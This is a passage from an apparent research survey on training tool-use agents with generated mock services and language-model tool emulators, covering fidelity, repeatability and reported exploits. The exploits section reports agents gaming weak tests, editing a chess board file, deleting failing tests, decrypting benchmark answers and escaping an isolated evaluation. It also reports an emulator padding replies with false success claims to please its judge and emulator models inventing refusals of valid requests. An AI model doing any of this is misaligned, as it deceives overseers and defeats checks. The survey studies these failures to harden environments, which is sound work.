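Song and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate about 9,000 rollouts by a stronger model in 140 of the environments, then used reinforcement learning in the other 51. Their 8B agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 28.88 to 37.00 after imitation and to 41.88 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 37.62, so the environments were also useful for training without demonstrations.

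In the tests by Wang and colleagues, EnvScaler's 8B agent beat AWM's on τ²-bench, scoring 39.39% against 33.45%. But it scored 36.83 on BFCLv3, 17 points below the untrained model, and solved 10 MCP-Universe tasks, two fewer than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench.

The test format is a more likely reason for the BFCLv3 loss. AWM agents don't call a shop's tools directly. They call one general tool that lists what is available and another that takes the chosen tool's name and inputs, and the penalty for malformed calls pushes them to use both correctly. Wang and colleagues converted all three tests to this format, which EnvScaler's agent had never practised. Two other teams later tested the same 8B agents in the usual format, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, and Tang and colleagues got similar results:

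| BFCL category | Tested by | Before training | AWM | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn (non-live) | Wang and colleagues, two-tool format | 59.58 | 80.44 | 33.67 |
| | Xu and colleagues, usual format | 88.09 | 88.47 | 86.40 |
| | Tang and colleagues, usual format | 87.77 | 87.52 | 87.42 |
| Multi-turn | Wang and colleagues, two-tool format | 43.88 | 45.00 | 45.00 |
| | Xu and colleagues, usual format | 42.09 | 42.81 | 52.25 |
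| | Tang and colleagues, usual format | 39.88 | 39.75 | 44.50 |

In the usual format, the untrained model already gets about 88% of the single-turn calls right and AWM training adds almost nothing, so much of AWM's gain on BFCLv3 probably came from practice with the two-tool format. EnvScaler's loss also disappears. On multi-turn tasks, EnvScaler training raises the score by 10.2 and 4.6 points in the two later tests, while AWM training barely changes it.

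These later tests may in turn be unfair to AWM, because its agents trained on a shortened history. When Wang and colleagues gave their 4B agent the full history, its τ²-bench score fell from 22.57% to 9.35%. An agent can perform much worse under conditions that differ from its training, whatever kind of tools it trained on.

In later tests, agents trained with code-built tools did not consistently beat those trained with emulated ones. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the 8B agent trained with their small emulator beat AWM's in five of six categories and EnvScaler's in all six. At 4B, EnvScaler's agent won four of the six. The emulator also had adjustable difficulty, which neither code-built system offered.

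Xu and colleagues found that two agents tied on τ²-bench, each averaging 38.5%. Li, Inan and colleagues trained one of them with an emulator. The other came from *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which generates executable environments from scratch and tests their tools by running them. But the emulator-trained agent scored only 1.47% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, so its skills were narrow.

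Xu and colleagues' own agent has no separate environment. After each tool call, the same model writes the reply it expects from the tool and continues from there, and training rewards both roles when the task succeeds. The 8B version scored 36.7% on τ²-bench, up from 30.0%. This saves the work of building a separate environment, but it could teach the model to write replies that make its tasks easier.

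*VULCAN* adds less to the comparison because it reports no emulated alternative. It generates deterministic code from tool descriptions, and its developers used 232 tools to build 14 environments and collect 78,000 training examples. Five Qwen and Phi models trained to imitate those examples improved by 10.5% to 15.8% over their original versions, which shows that code-built environments can supply good demonstrations.

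### How much the bugs matter

The reviewers who reported bugs in 74% and 83% of AWM's environments also judged 14.0% and 11.5% of its tasks impossible to complete. For EnvScaler, they judged 57.1% and 46.8% of tasks impossible, even though they found fewer bugs per environment. EnvScaler's 100 trial calls check the tools one by one, which probably doesn't reveal whether an agent can finish a whole task with them. Wang and colleagues, who have an interest in the result, made this comparison using language models as the reviewers.

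The team manually inspected AWM's bugs and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values, and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. A better generator did not remove the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code ran successfully 99% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5's, but the reviewer found bugs in 89% of Claude's environments and 83% of GPT-5's.

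Roughly 4% of training rollouts hit an environment error and earned a reward of 0, like any other failure. An impossible task does little harm, because a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal. A bug does more harm when it breaks the sensible way to complete a task but leaves a strange one working. For example, if the proper refund tool crashes but a general "edit order" tool still works, the agent learns to edit orders instead.

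Blocked tasks also make the environments look harder than they are. Depending on the agent's size, 24% to 28% of the training tasks were never solved, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of real difficulty. If 12% to 14% of tasks are impossible, up to half of the unsolved ones may be broken.

Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*. They turn programming problems into environments by making parts of a known solution into tools. A model then writes ten programs that try to solve the problem using only those tools, and they keep the environment only if at least one program passes every test. This proves that each remaining environment can be solved, but its tools may still have other bugs.

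Training on this collection of environments improved a 32-billion-parameter agent by 8.7 points on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, although the environments look nothing like a shop. In one, the agent has to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list by looking up one position at a time. Agents must therefore learn some general skills from code-built tools, such as reading a reply before making the next call.

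Variety seems to matter more than removing every bug. AWM's environments all came from the same pipeline, yet training on ten of them made the 4B agent worse, while training on a hundred or more improved it. Song and colleagues likewise found that gains from imitation were fastest between zero and 20 environments and slowed after that.

### What clean code leaves out

Generated mocks have bugs, and they also leave out some of the complications of real services. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler doesn't simulate delays, network problems or the error patterns of real systems, and that its business rules may differ from real ones. AWM leaves out logins and access control. For example, a real shop may pay a refund and then time out before confirming it. An agent trained only on a mock shop that answers every request at once has never seen a timeout, so it may send the refund again.

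*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to environments built with the ScaleEnv pipeline. The code still runs each tool call, but a language model sometimes changes the reply before the agent sees it. It may turn the reply into an error, cut it short, add false information or bury the answer in irrelevant detail. The paper also makes some simulated customers vague, inconsistent or long-winded.

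They add noise to at most half of the 64 rollouts for a task and score each rollout only against others of its kind, noisy or clean, so an agent isn't penalised for the noise. They increase the noise only when the success rate on noisy rollouts is within five percentage points of the rate on clean ones.

An 8B agent trained without noise solved 46.5% of τ²-bench's retail tasks under clean conditions and 31.8% when the test included similar faults. Training with noise raised these scores to 47.6% and 36.4%. Across six areas of customer service and shopping, it raised scores by an average of 1.3 points without faults and 3.8 points with them.

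The amount and timing of the noise mattered a great deal. On food-delivery tasks with faults, the agent scored 11.75% before training, 16.00% after clean training and 21.50% after training with controlled noise. After training with noise in every rollout, it scored only 13.25%, and it also did much worse on clean tasks than after clean training. An emulator's random mistakes may therefore not make an agent more robust.

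Some of the same researchers helped build AgentNoiseBench, the faulty version of the test, and it uses the same two broad categories, user noise and tool noise. The gain on it may therefore overstate how well the agent would cope with a real payment service. The small but consistent gains on the clean tests don't have this problem. Chen, Cai and colleagues also didn't measure how often real tools fail, so a developer would still have to choose realistic error rates, ideally from the service's own logs.

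### The missing comparison with hand-written mocks

No published experiment appears to train the same agent on a hand-written mock and a generated mock of the same service, or to compare either with training on the service itself. Developers often prefer generated mocks because people can't write enough environments by hand. Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, argue that hand-crafted collections contain too few tasks for large-scale reinforcement learning. AWM's poor result with ten environments is consistent with this, but those environments were generated, so it doesn't show how an agent would do with ten careful hand-written ones.

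An agent that will work in only one application may not need hundreds of environments. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a training environment for workflows in Atlassian's workplace software, written in a few hundred lines of Python, that computes each reward in under a second. A developer can read all of that code and check it against the real product, which is impractical for 526 generated environments of 2,000 lines each.

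The nearest comparison with real services is also indirect. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, TOUCAN-7B, an agent trained on rollouts from real MCP servers, averaged 20.2 across three tests, while AWM's 8B agent averaged 28.6 and EnvScaler's 31.9. But TOUCAN-7B is a smaller model that learned from recorded rollouts, so its lower score is weak evidence about the value of real tools. For a fair test, researchers could generate a mock of WooCommerce from its documentation, have a programmer write another, and train identical agents on each mock and on the real software in containers. All three agents could use the same tasks and the same check of the final orders, and then be tested on a real shop that none had practised on.

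## Measured fidelity and repeatability of emulators

Agents can learn from an emulator that makes many mistakes, so training results are a poor measure of emulator accuracy. Several teams have measured accuracy directly. Some compared an emulator's replies with recordings of real tools, some checked its record of the state against the output of running code, and some only had another model judge whether its replies were plausible. Scores range from about 90% for plausibility to below 10% for the hardest state changes, so they depend as much on the measure as on the model.

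### Replies compared with recordings

AgentWorldBench, the test that comes with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, consists of 2,170 recorded actions and the real environments' replies to them. To collect them, the Qwen Team had five strong agents attempt tasks from nine existing benchmarks, covering seven kinds of environment. It then gave each emulator the preceding conversation and the agent's next action, and had it predict the reply. In the text environments, the team used the first turn of each rollout, the last turn and three in between.

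GPT-5.2 judges each prediction next to the real reply and scores five qualities from 1 to 5:

- format: does the reply have the structure the real tool uses?
- factuality: are the file contents, search results and values right?
- consistency: does the reply agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- realism: does it resemble the real tool's behavior and style?
- quality: is it complete, without padding?

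When a command prints a file, the judge requires the contents to be identical. Details that the emulator can't determine, such as the exact version of a preinstalled program, need only be plausible. For example, the judge accepts a process ID of 42731 in place of the real 18204, because both are valid numbers.

The team averages the scores for the five qualities and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares its specialised 397-billion-parameter emulator with the general model it started from and with GPT-5.4, the best of the models from other developers.

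| Environment | Specialised emulator | Same model before specialised training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 68.49 | 64.44 | 66.29 |
| MCP tools | 68.24 | 68.31 | 70.10 |
| Command line | 57.73 | 55.30 | 53.69 |
| Search | 37.82 | 30.81 | 37.26 |
| All seven | 58.71 | 54.74 | 58.25 |

Search is hard to emulate because the results depend on the web, which keeps changing and is too large to fit in a prompt. An emulator asked for results on a recent film has to produce titles, web addresses and facts from memory. The judge also gives no credit for factuality if the results contradict the reference answer, even if they look believable. In software engineering, by contrast, the agent has often already opened the file it is editing, so much of what the emulator needs is in the conversation.

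Although search is hard to emulate accurately, it is easy to emulate well enough for training. Agents trained on emulated search matched those trained on Google, because getting better results for better queries is useful practice even when the pages don't exist.

If the scale runs from 0 for a rating of 1 to 100 for a rating of 5, a score of 58.71 corresponds to an average rating of about 3.3, and the search score to about 2.5. The scores are not percentages of correct replies. They also depend on the judge. Of the three judges the team tried, GPT-5.2 was the harshest and the best at telling real replies from emulated ones. All three ranked the emulators in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

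The score also doesn't show whether an error helps the agent. An emulator that wrongly rejects a valid refund and one that wrongly approves a $400 refund on a $40 lamp might both get a 2 for factuality, but only the second teaches the agent to overpay. The Qwen Team doesn't report these two kinds of error separately. While training its emulator with a similar judge, the team did find that the emulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge scored them higher. An agent reading such a reply would believe its call had worked. The team countered this by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed code checks and by giving no credit for self-praise where the reply had to match exactly.

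*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested general language models as simulators of text games in 2024 and found them unreliable. Since then, general models have improved, and developers have begun to train models specifically as emulators. This training helps small models most. It raised the score of the Qwen Team's 35-billion-parameter model from 47.73 to 56.39, while the large model gained four points. GPT-5.4, without any such training, came within half a point of the best score. These tests differ from the text games, so they don't show how much progress there has been. General models are still unreliable when one call changes several things.

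### State compared with running code

Liu and colleagues tested exactly that, using generated mocks from EnvScaler. GPT-5.4's average of 22.7% on state-changing calls, even with the state and the tool's code in its prompt, conceals a steep drop. In an expanded test, they took 100 calls for each number of recorded changes and ran seven leading models from early 2026:

| Changes made by the call | Correct final state, worst to best model |
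|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |

The small recovery at seven changes comes from repetitive calls, such as blocking seven consecutive dates in a calendar, where one pattern covers every change. Most business operations are less regular. For example, a refund makes five different changes when it adds a refund record, updates the order's total and status, restocks the lamp and logs the time.

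Among failures on calls with three or more changes, only 23% to 28% involved an unpredictable value generated at run time, such as a clock reading. Omitted side effects were more common. When a call should have created a new record, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of these failures. Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped, and the best of them got only 24.7% of state-changing calls right.

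The agent usually can't see these errors. When a call with one to five changes left the wrong state, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had far fewer matching replies, mostly because they left off the wrapper around the message. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer as emulators, since a monitoring program could detect that something was wrong.

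In this test, the models were more likely to invent a rule than to ignore a real one. All seven left the state unchanged on each of the 20 calls that should have failed, so an emulator that can read the rule about refund limits will probably enforce it, though 20 calls is a small sample. But when given three valid wildlife observations to save, four models refused, either calling correct latitudes invalid or reporting duplicates among observations made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the prompt listed it as in progress.

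Invented refusals hurt the agent, but unrecorded side effects can hurt or help it. If the emulator doesn't record a refund, the agent may issue it twice and fail the task. If it confirms a purchase but doesn't reduce the gift card's balance, the agent can spend the same money again. Liu and colleagues don't count how often each happens.

After specialised training on 6,230 examples, a 4-billion-parameter model got 80% of one-change calls right, compared with 72% for the best of the seven large models on the original test. It got 2% of five-change calls right. Training a small model therefore seems worthwhile for simple record-keeping tools, but the trained model isn't a reliable substitute for a database.

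### GTM, a small emulator for many tools

*GTM* describes the Generalist Tool Model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that stands in for any tool described in its prompt. Its developers collected more than 20,000 tool descriptions and had a larger language model write example calls and replies, multi-turn conversations, and faulty calls with suitable error messages. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these examples.

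The reported average accuracy is 89.4%, with 95.5% on single calls, 86.7% on calls within a conversation and 86.1% on recognising and explaining faulty calls. The starting model averaged 61.2%, and a general Qwen model with 14 billion parameters averaged 85.8%. These figures measure plausibility, because the judge, another Qwen model, checked whether each reply was well formed, logical, relevant and complete without comparing it with a real tool's output. An invented price for the lamp would therefore pass. The 89.4% can't be compared with AgentWorldBench's 58.71, and it doesn't show that a small model imitates tools better.

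GTM takes 0.48 seconds per call, compared with 0.92 seconds for the commercial search service its developers used. The speedup was larger in training, where each step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 with the search service. Most of the additional speedup probably comes from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests a minute, as any locally run emulator would.

The performance of agents trained on GTM gives a rough check on its accuracy. With search, which resembles tools in GTM's training data, an agent trained on GTM peaked at 0.418 on the validation questions, compared with 0.424 for one trained on the real service. With a document-retrieval tool that the developers had kept out of GTM's training data, the agent's score rose to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse and did as well as using the real tool throughout. GTM's prompt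 contained the correct answers during this training, but that didn't make up for the tool being unfamiliar.

GTM has been tested against a real tool's output only for a third tool, which compiles and times programs for graphics processors. The developers retrained GTM on real results from that tool. It was then 91% accurate in judging whether a program compiled and 96% accurate in judging whether it ran correctly. On correctness, its precision was 94.6% and its recall 71.1%. If those figures refer to correct programs, GTM passed few faulty programs but rejected 29% of correct ones, so most of its errors went against the agent, which is less dangerous than rewarding faulty work. Training an agent with GTM took an eleventh of the time needed with the real tool, but only 5% of the resulting agent's programs matched the speed of the standard version, compared with 8% for the agent trained on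 the real one.

### The same call twice

An emulator can also return different results for the same action. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, measured this before choosing a model to simulate an iPhone in a test of agents. Their prompt lists the state of each app and what each action should return, and requires that the same action in the same state always make the same changes. In 275 runs across 55 scenarios, they checked whether identical actions produced identical replies and state changes.

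Claude Opus 4.5 was consistent 93.3% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 85.2% and GPT-5 83.6%. If these figures are the chance that a single call repeats exactly, a ten-call rollout would repeat in full about half the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and about one time in six with GPT-5. Many of the differences were small, such as a slightly different coordinate or wording, and all three models changed the right kinds of data at least 96% of the time. The measure may also be too strict because its definition ignores context. For example, a status check should give a different answer after the status has changed. However, few training emulators have such detailed instructions, and those without a recorded state can vary more.

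Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, but with commercial models this doesn't guarantee identical output. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes the variation to request batching by providers, unannounced model updates and changes to low-level code. Running the model locally gives more control. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), a project on simulating history, achieved exact repetition by fixing software versions, turning off random sampling and reloading the model between calls, though small differences remained between types of hardware. Reloading the model for each of several hundred thousand tool calls would be impractical.

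Even a perfectly repeatable model is guaranteed to give the same output only for an identical prompt. Emulators usually read the conversation so far, so two agents that reach the same state by different routes give the emulator different prompts. For example, one agent may look up the customer before the order, while another goes straight to the order. The emulator can then invent different prices for the same lamp, even at temperature zero.

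#### A table of past replies

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, address this by sharing replies between rollouts. They generated 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of about four invented tools, and used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the emulator. For each task, the system keeps a table of past calls and their replies:

1. The agent calls get_order("1042"). The table is empty, so the emulator invents an order for a $40 lamp, and the system stores the call and the reply.
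2. In another rollout of the same task, the agent makes the same request, perhaps writing the number as "#1042".
3. The emulator finds the earlier call in its prompt, recognises that the two mean the same thing and returns the same $40 lamp.
4. If no earlier call matches, the emulator writes a new reply, which joins the table.

The emulator does the matching and the writing in one pass, and the table is small enough to fit in the prompt without a search system. With 16 rollouts of ten calls each, the table could hold at most 160 entries. After training it held 30.1 on average, although each rollout had about 13 interactions, some of them with a simulated customer, so most calls must have been repeats. Lyu and colleagues write that the table greatly improves training stability, but their main experiments don't compare runs with and without it. They found that an emulator with 235 billion parameters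 produced no better agents than the one with 30 billion.

The design suits tools that only look things up. It is riskier for tools that change the state, because each entry records the tool and its inputs but not the state at the time. Suppose one agent refunds the lamp and then calls get_order, which reports the refund. A second agent that has refunded nothing makes the same call and may receive the stored answer. It would conclude that the work was already done, and a judge that trusts the replies might agree. Adding the earlier state changes to each entry would prevent this, but the emulator would then have to track the state correctly. (Some published systems also store replies outside the prompt, an approach that belongs with the mixed designs.)

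### Variation in real software and in mocks

Real software varies too, mostly in less harmful ways:

| Tool | What can differ between identical calls | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | Content, ranking, delays, outages | Record replies and replay them |
| Real software in a container | Clock, process IDs, session tokens, timing of background jobs | Restore a saved state and, where possible, fix the clock |
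| Mock | Clock and random identifiers, if the code uses them | Fix the clock and the random seed |
| Emulator | Wording, invented facts, how it applies rules | Supply the state, store replies, keep the same model version |

Concurrency is the hardest of these to control in a container. If an agent issues a refund and immediately checks the order, the status it sees can depend on whether a background job has updated it yet, so two otherwise identical rollouts may diverge. The real shop behaves this way too, so the agent may benefit from learning to check again.

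*EnvPilot* (2026) gives an idea of the total variation between runs when an agent works with real software. Its developers ran the agent, which installs and configures software, three times on the same 112 tasks at temperature zero, and it completed 84, 78 and 87 of them. They attribute the differences to the language model and to outside factors such as network delays and changing replies from online services, but the test can't separate the two.

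Mocks make that separation possible. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten mock tools, such as calendars, email and weather, that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between two runs must come from the agent. Generated mocks can be slightly less repeatable. Many of the EnvScaler tools that Liu and colleagues tested write the current time into a record, and some build a record's identifier from it. A developer can remove that variation by replacing the system clock with a fixed one.

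### Contradictions over long rollouts

These studies omit the most important test for training, which is how well an emulator performs over 10 or 20 calls when its own earlier mistakes carry forward. Both measure only one step at a time, because AgentWorldBench supplies the real history before each prediction and Liu and colleagues supply the correct state.

GTM's developers checked whether each reply in a conversation agreed with what came before, and GTM's replies passed 99.0% of the time. But the starting model passed 98.4% of the time before any training, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model passed 94.8% of the time even though its replies met all the criteria only 5.2% of the time. Since nearly every model passes, this check can't show much about whether an emulator contradicts itself.

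In an encouraging example from the Qwen Team, its emulator handled nine successive calls to the note-taking service Notion, keeping the same user ID throughout and linking each block of text to the right page. However, this is a selected case, and most of those details were visible in the conversation.

The one-step results give a rough estimate of how errors accumulate. If errors were independent, the best of the seven models, which got 81% of one-change calls right, would keep the state correct through four such calls 43% of the time, and the worst, which got 53% right, would do so 8% of the time. The share of spoiled rollouts should be lower than these figures imply, because many of the errors would never matter to the task. An emulator that has to reconstruct the state from the conversation would probably do worse. A developer with a mock of even one service could measure this properly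 by sending the same sequence of calls to the mock and the emulator, with the emulator seeing only its own replies, and recording when the two first disagree on something that affects the task.

### Which tools emulators imitate well

How well an emulator can imitate a tool depends largely on how much information it needs that isn't in its prompt, and on how much each call changes.

Emulators do best with tools that keep no records and whose replies need only be plausible, such as a weather forecast in an exercise on choosing the right tool. They also handle malformed calls well, because the tool's description is enough to spot a missing input. They are next best at reading and editing files already in the conversation, then at updating a single field when the prompt contains the current record.

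Emulation of command-line tools is less predictable. The Qwen Team's emulator could count the 53 bytes in a short file, character by character, but it couldn't work out the numbers that a program would draw from a seeded random generator. The real program produces the same numbers every time, while an emulator can only make up numbers in the right format, so any task that depends on the exact result needs the real program.

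Search engines draw on an enormous amount of information that an emulator can't see, but they keep no record of what the agent has done. The emulator will get facts wrong, and this does limited damage as long as the prompt specifies the answer that matters and the agent doesn't learn the rest as fact. Shops, banks and booking systems are the hardest to emulate because they hold records that the emulator can't see unless someone supplies them, and a single call may change five or more records.

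Tools tied to a particular company's platform are also hard to emulate. GTM's developers compared their invented tools with more than 39,000 real ones listed on an MCP marketplace and found an overlap of just over 20%. Server-management tools and connections to services such as Slack, Discord and GitHub were largely outside that overlap. GTM's training included little like them, and the developers consider them hard to simulate without access to the underlying systems.

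## Reported exploits in each kind of environment

An emulator's most dangerous mistakes are those that raise the reward, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, given enough policies to choose from, some bad policy will almost inevitably score higher than a good one in an imperfect model of the environment.

In published cases, each kind of environment has a different weak point. Real software usually behaves correctly, but the agent exploits something the developers left accessible, such as an answer, the tests or the scorer. A hand-written mock carries out requests that the real service would refuse, or reports changes that it never makes. A model emulating a tool can confirm things that never happened, and its prompt often contains the answer the agent is looking for.

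Most of these cases come from benchmarks, where a flaw distorts the score. An agent trained in an environment with the same flaw would learn to exploit it.

### Answers, tests and scorers around real software

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a search for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models were told to pass the tasks by cheating, but could not see the verifier's code. A language-model judge, whose verdicts people audited, found exploits in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a common test of leading models, 47 of the 89 tasks had one. These tasks can be passed by cheating, though an agent that isn't told to cheat might never try. Still, a training run of 100,000 rollouts gives it many chances to stumble on an exploit.

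Weak tests can reward bad work even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 rollouts from the data used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change to the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described. Probably few of these were deliberate. More likely, the agent fixed only part of the problem, and the rollout counted as a success because the tests didn't check the rest.

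Other exploits depend on data that the agent can reach. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors. The correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where the agent's program could read them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game, while the earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. In training, a loophole spreads fastest on tasks that the agent can't otherwise do.

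*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists cases in which the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. On coding problems with no honest solution, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating.

Figures from training itself are rarer. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's summary of a later Anthropic system card, reports that in the coding environments with the most easily cheated graders, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded and 6% were actively exploitative. Anthropic chose those environments for their high risk, so rates elsewhere are probably lower.

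Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation reached an outside company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of the fixes are routine. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing leftover data before each task, keeping the correct answers where the agent can't read them, and running a known solution to confirm that the task works. They also recommend looking for odd patterns of success, since an agent that passes the hard tasks and fails the easy ones may have found a shortcut. When they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points.

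Tests that block exploits are hard to write. In the audit of coding environments, a language model judged whether new tests would block the known exploits, and the researchers then ran the tests on both the correct fix and the exploit. Of the 61 favorable verdicts that they could check this way, 30 were wrong. The judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but only one had. The search for exploits also made errors, since the model had correctly solved three of the 14 tasks that first looked exploitable. Developers therefore need to run every repaired verifier on a correct solution, which should pass, and on the exploit, which should fail.

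### Answers on the open web

An agent with live search can find a test's answers on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some runs, the model also recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

*Glasseek* (2026), on training and testing search agents, reports similar cases from logs. One agent saw a search result labelled as the correct answer to its question, then opened the paper to look for that answer. In another case, a published record of a different agent's attempt exposed the answer and the steps to reach it.

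In training, an agent rewarded for such a find would learn to search for the test instead of the subject. Blocking the pages helps until someone posts a new one. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that keep changing, and a developer who uses recorded pages needs to remove the leaks only once. The invented worlds of *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoid the problem, since no public page can hold an answer about a phone that doesn't exist, but the emulator has the answer in its own prompt.

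### Missing rules and false confirmations in mocks

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked whether mock tools do what their descriptions promise. They audited 34 tools that are supposed to change something, in four benchmarks, and confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader. They later covered all 25 such tools in AgentDojo, a security test for agents, and found that at least five differed from their descriptions. Some of the defects were:

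| Tool | What the agent reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: add data to a phone line | The line must be active | Adds data to suspended lines and bills for it |
| MedAgentBench: write to a patient's record | The request succeeded | Writes nothing |
| AgentDojo: change a scheduled payment | The agent can set whether the payment repeats | Can turn repetition on but not off, and reports an update either way |
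| AgentDojo: reserve a rental car | The booking has an end time | Repeats the end time in the confirmation but doesn't store it |
| AgentDojo: cancel a calendar event | The event will no longer appear | Keeps listing the event |

The phone tool once had the right check, but someone had disabled it. To test the verifier, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solutions use the tool and changed each solution to suspend the line before adding data and reactivate it afterwards. The verifier gave full marks to all 1,120 altered solutions. After the researchers restored the check, the verifier failed all of them.

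This clear flaw may never have affected a score, because none of the original solutions adds data to a suspended line and an agent has no reason to suspend a working one first. It would matter much more in a training set where many customers' lines start out suspended. An agent that skipped the status check would then earn the same reward, with fewer calls, as one that reactivated the line first.

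MedAgentBench, a test on simulated health records, deliberately lets only read requests reach the records, as its paper documents, but the agent receives a message that its write succeeded. The grader looks for that message and checks the contents of the request, so scores on the 150 tasks that require a write don't depend on what the record contains afterwards. The score is still useful because the agent has to send the right request. In training, though, an agent that sensibly read the record back would find the old value and might repeat the write. It would learn from the reward to trust the confirmation and stop checking.

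#### Rewards for doing nothing

The best-known flaw in τ-bench is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In these tasks, customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%.

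A developer who trained on these tasks would reward an agent for doing nothing more than a third of the time. Tang and colleagues penalise an agent that calls no tools, but this can lead an agent to call tools when it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues use a format reward that encourages tool calls and penalises refusals. After training, their 8-billion-parameter agent's score on BFCL's hallucination tests, where an agent must resist inventing a tool call, fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They think the format reward probably caused the drop, although the 4-billion-parameter agent's score hardly changed and the largest agent's rose slightly. A better check for the airline would require the agent to look up the ticket and then tell the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

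Agents also take actions that the rules forbid when the mock's tools don't block them. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) analysed 1,980 old τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found 121 violations in which the airline's tools completed a forbidden booking, change or cancellation, and 131 in which the shop's tools completed a forbidden cancellation, return, exchange or modification. These were mostly failures to follow the rules rather than exploits, because τ-bench compares the whole final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change usually fails the task. A verifier that checked only whether customers got what they asked for would have rewarded these violations.

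#### Finding the flaws in mocks

Finding a flaw in a mock is harder than fixing it, which usually takes only a small change. The phone tool needed its old check restored, and if a tool's behavior is intentional, the developer can correct its description instead.

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote down what each tool should do, called it with valid and invalid inputs, and compared the state before and after. None of the 25 flags these tests raised on deliberately planted defects was a false alarm, but the tests missed most of the defects. Usually they had the right rule but never made a call that would break it. Reading the code found seven of the eight confirmed problems, and a simple scan of the code found the other. The test calls found one defect that everyone had missed, the cancelled event that stays in the calendar. Developers who generate hundreds of mocks can't read all the code themselves,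 so they probably need both methods, with a model doing much of the reading.

### Obliging emulators

Few published reports describe agents exploiting an emulated tool. Emulators might be hard to exploit, or few teams might have looked for exploits.

The clearest case of an agent exploiting a learned copy comes from robotics. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks that predict how a walking robot will move. The researchers rebuilt these simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, which included no falls. The simulators predicted new recordings accurately, but controllers trained in them learned movements far outside the data. These controllers fell in at most 0.2% of 512 attempts in the simulators, but in all 80 attempts in a physics program.

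An emulator trained only on successful refunds could have the same flaw, because its training data would contain no refused refunds. The robot's recordings needed to include failures. Using several networks instead of one didn't solve its problem, as one of the new controllers stood still and another fell every time.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, describes a similar tendency in text. As the agent explores situations the emulator never saw in training, the emulator's replies drift away from what a real environment would return.

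**Impossible actions.** Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that current language models can refuse an impossible action if the prompt contains the tool's code and the state. Six of the seven models also returned exactly the right error on 80% to 95% of those calls. Many training emulators have neither the code nor the state, so they can't determine which requests to refuse.

**False claims.** Nobody seems to have measured how often emulators treat a false claim as true, such as a claim that a manager approved the request. This would be easy to test by sending an emulator the same request with and without the claim.

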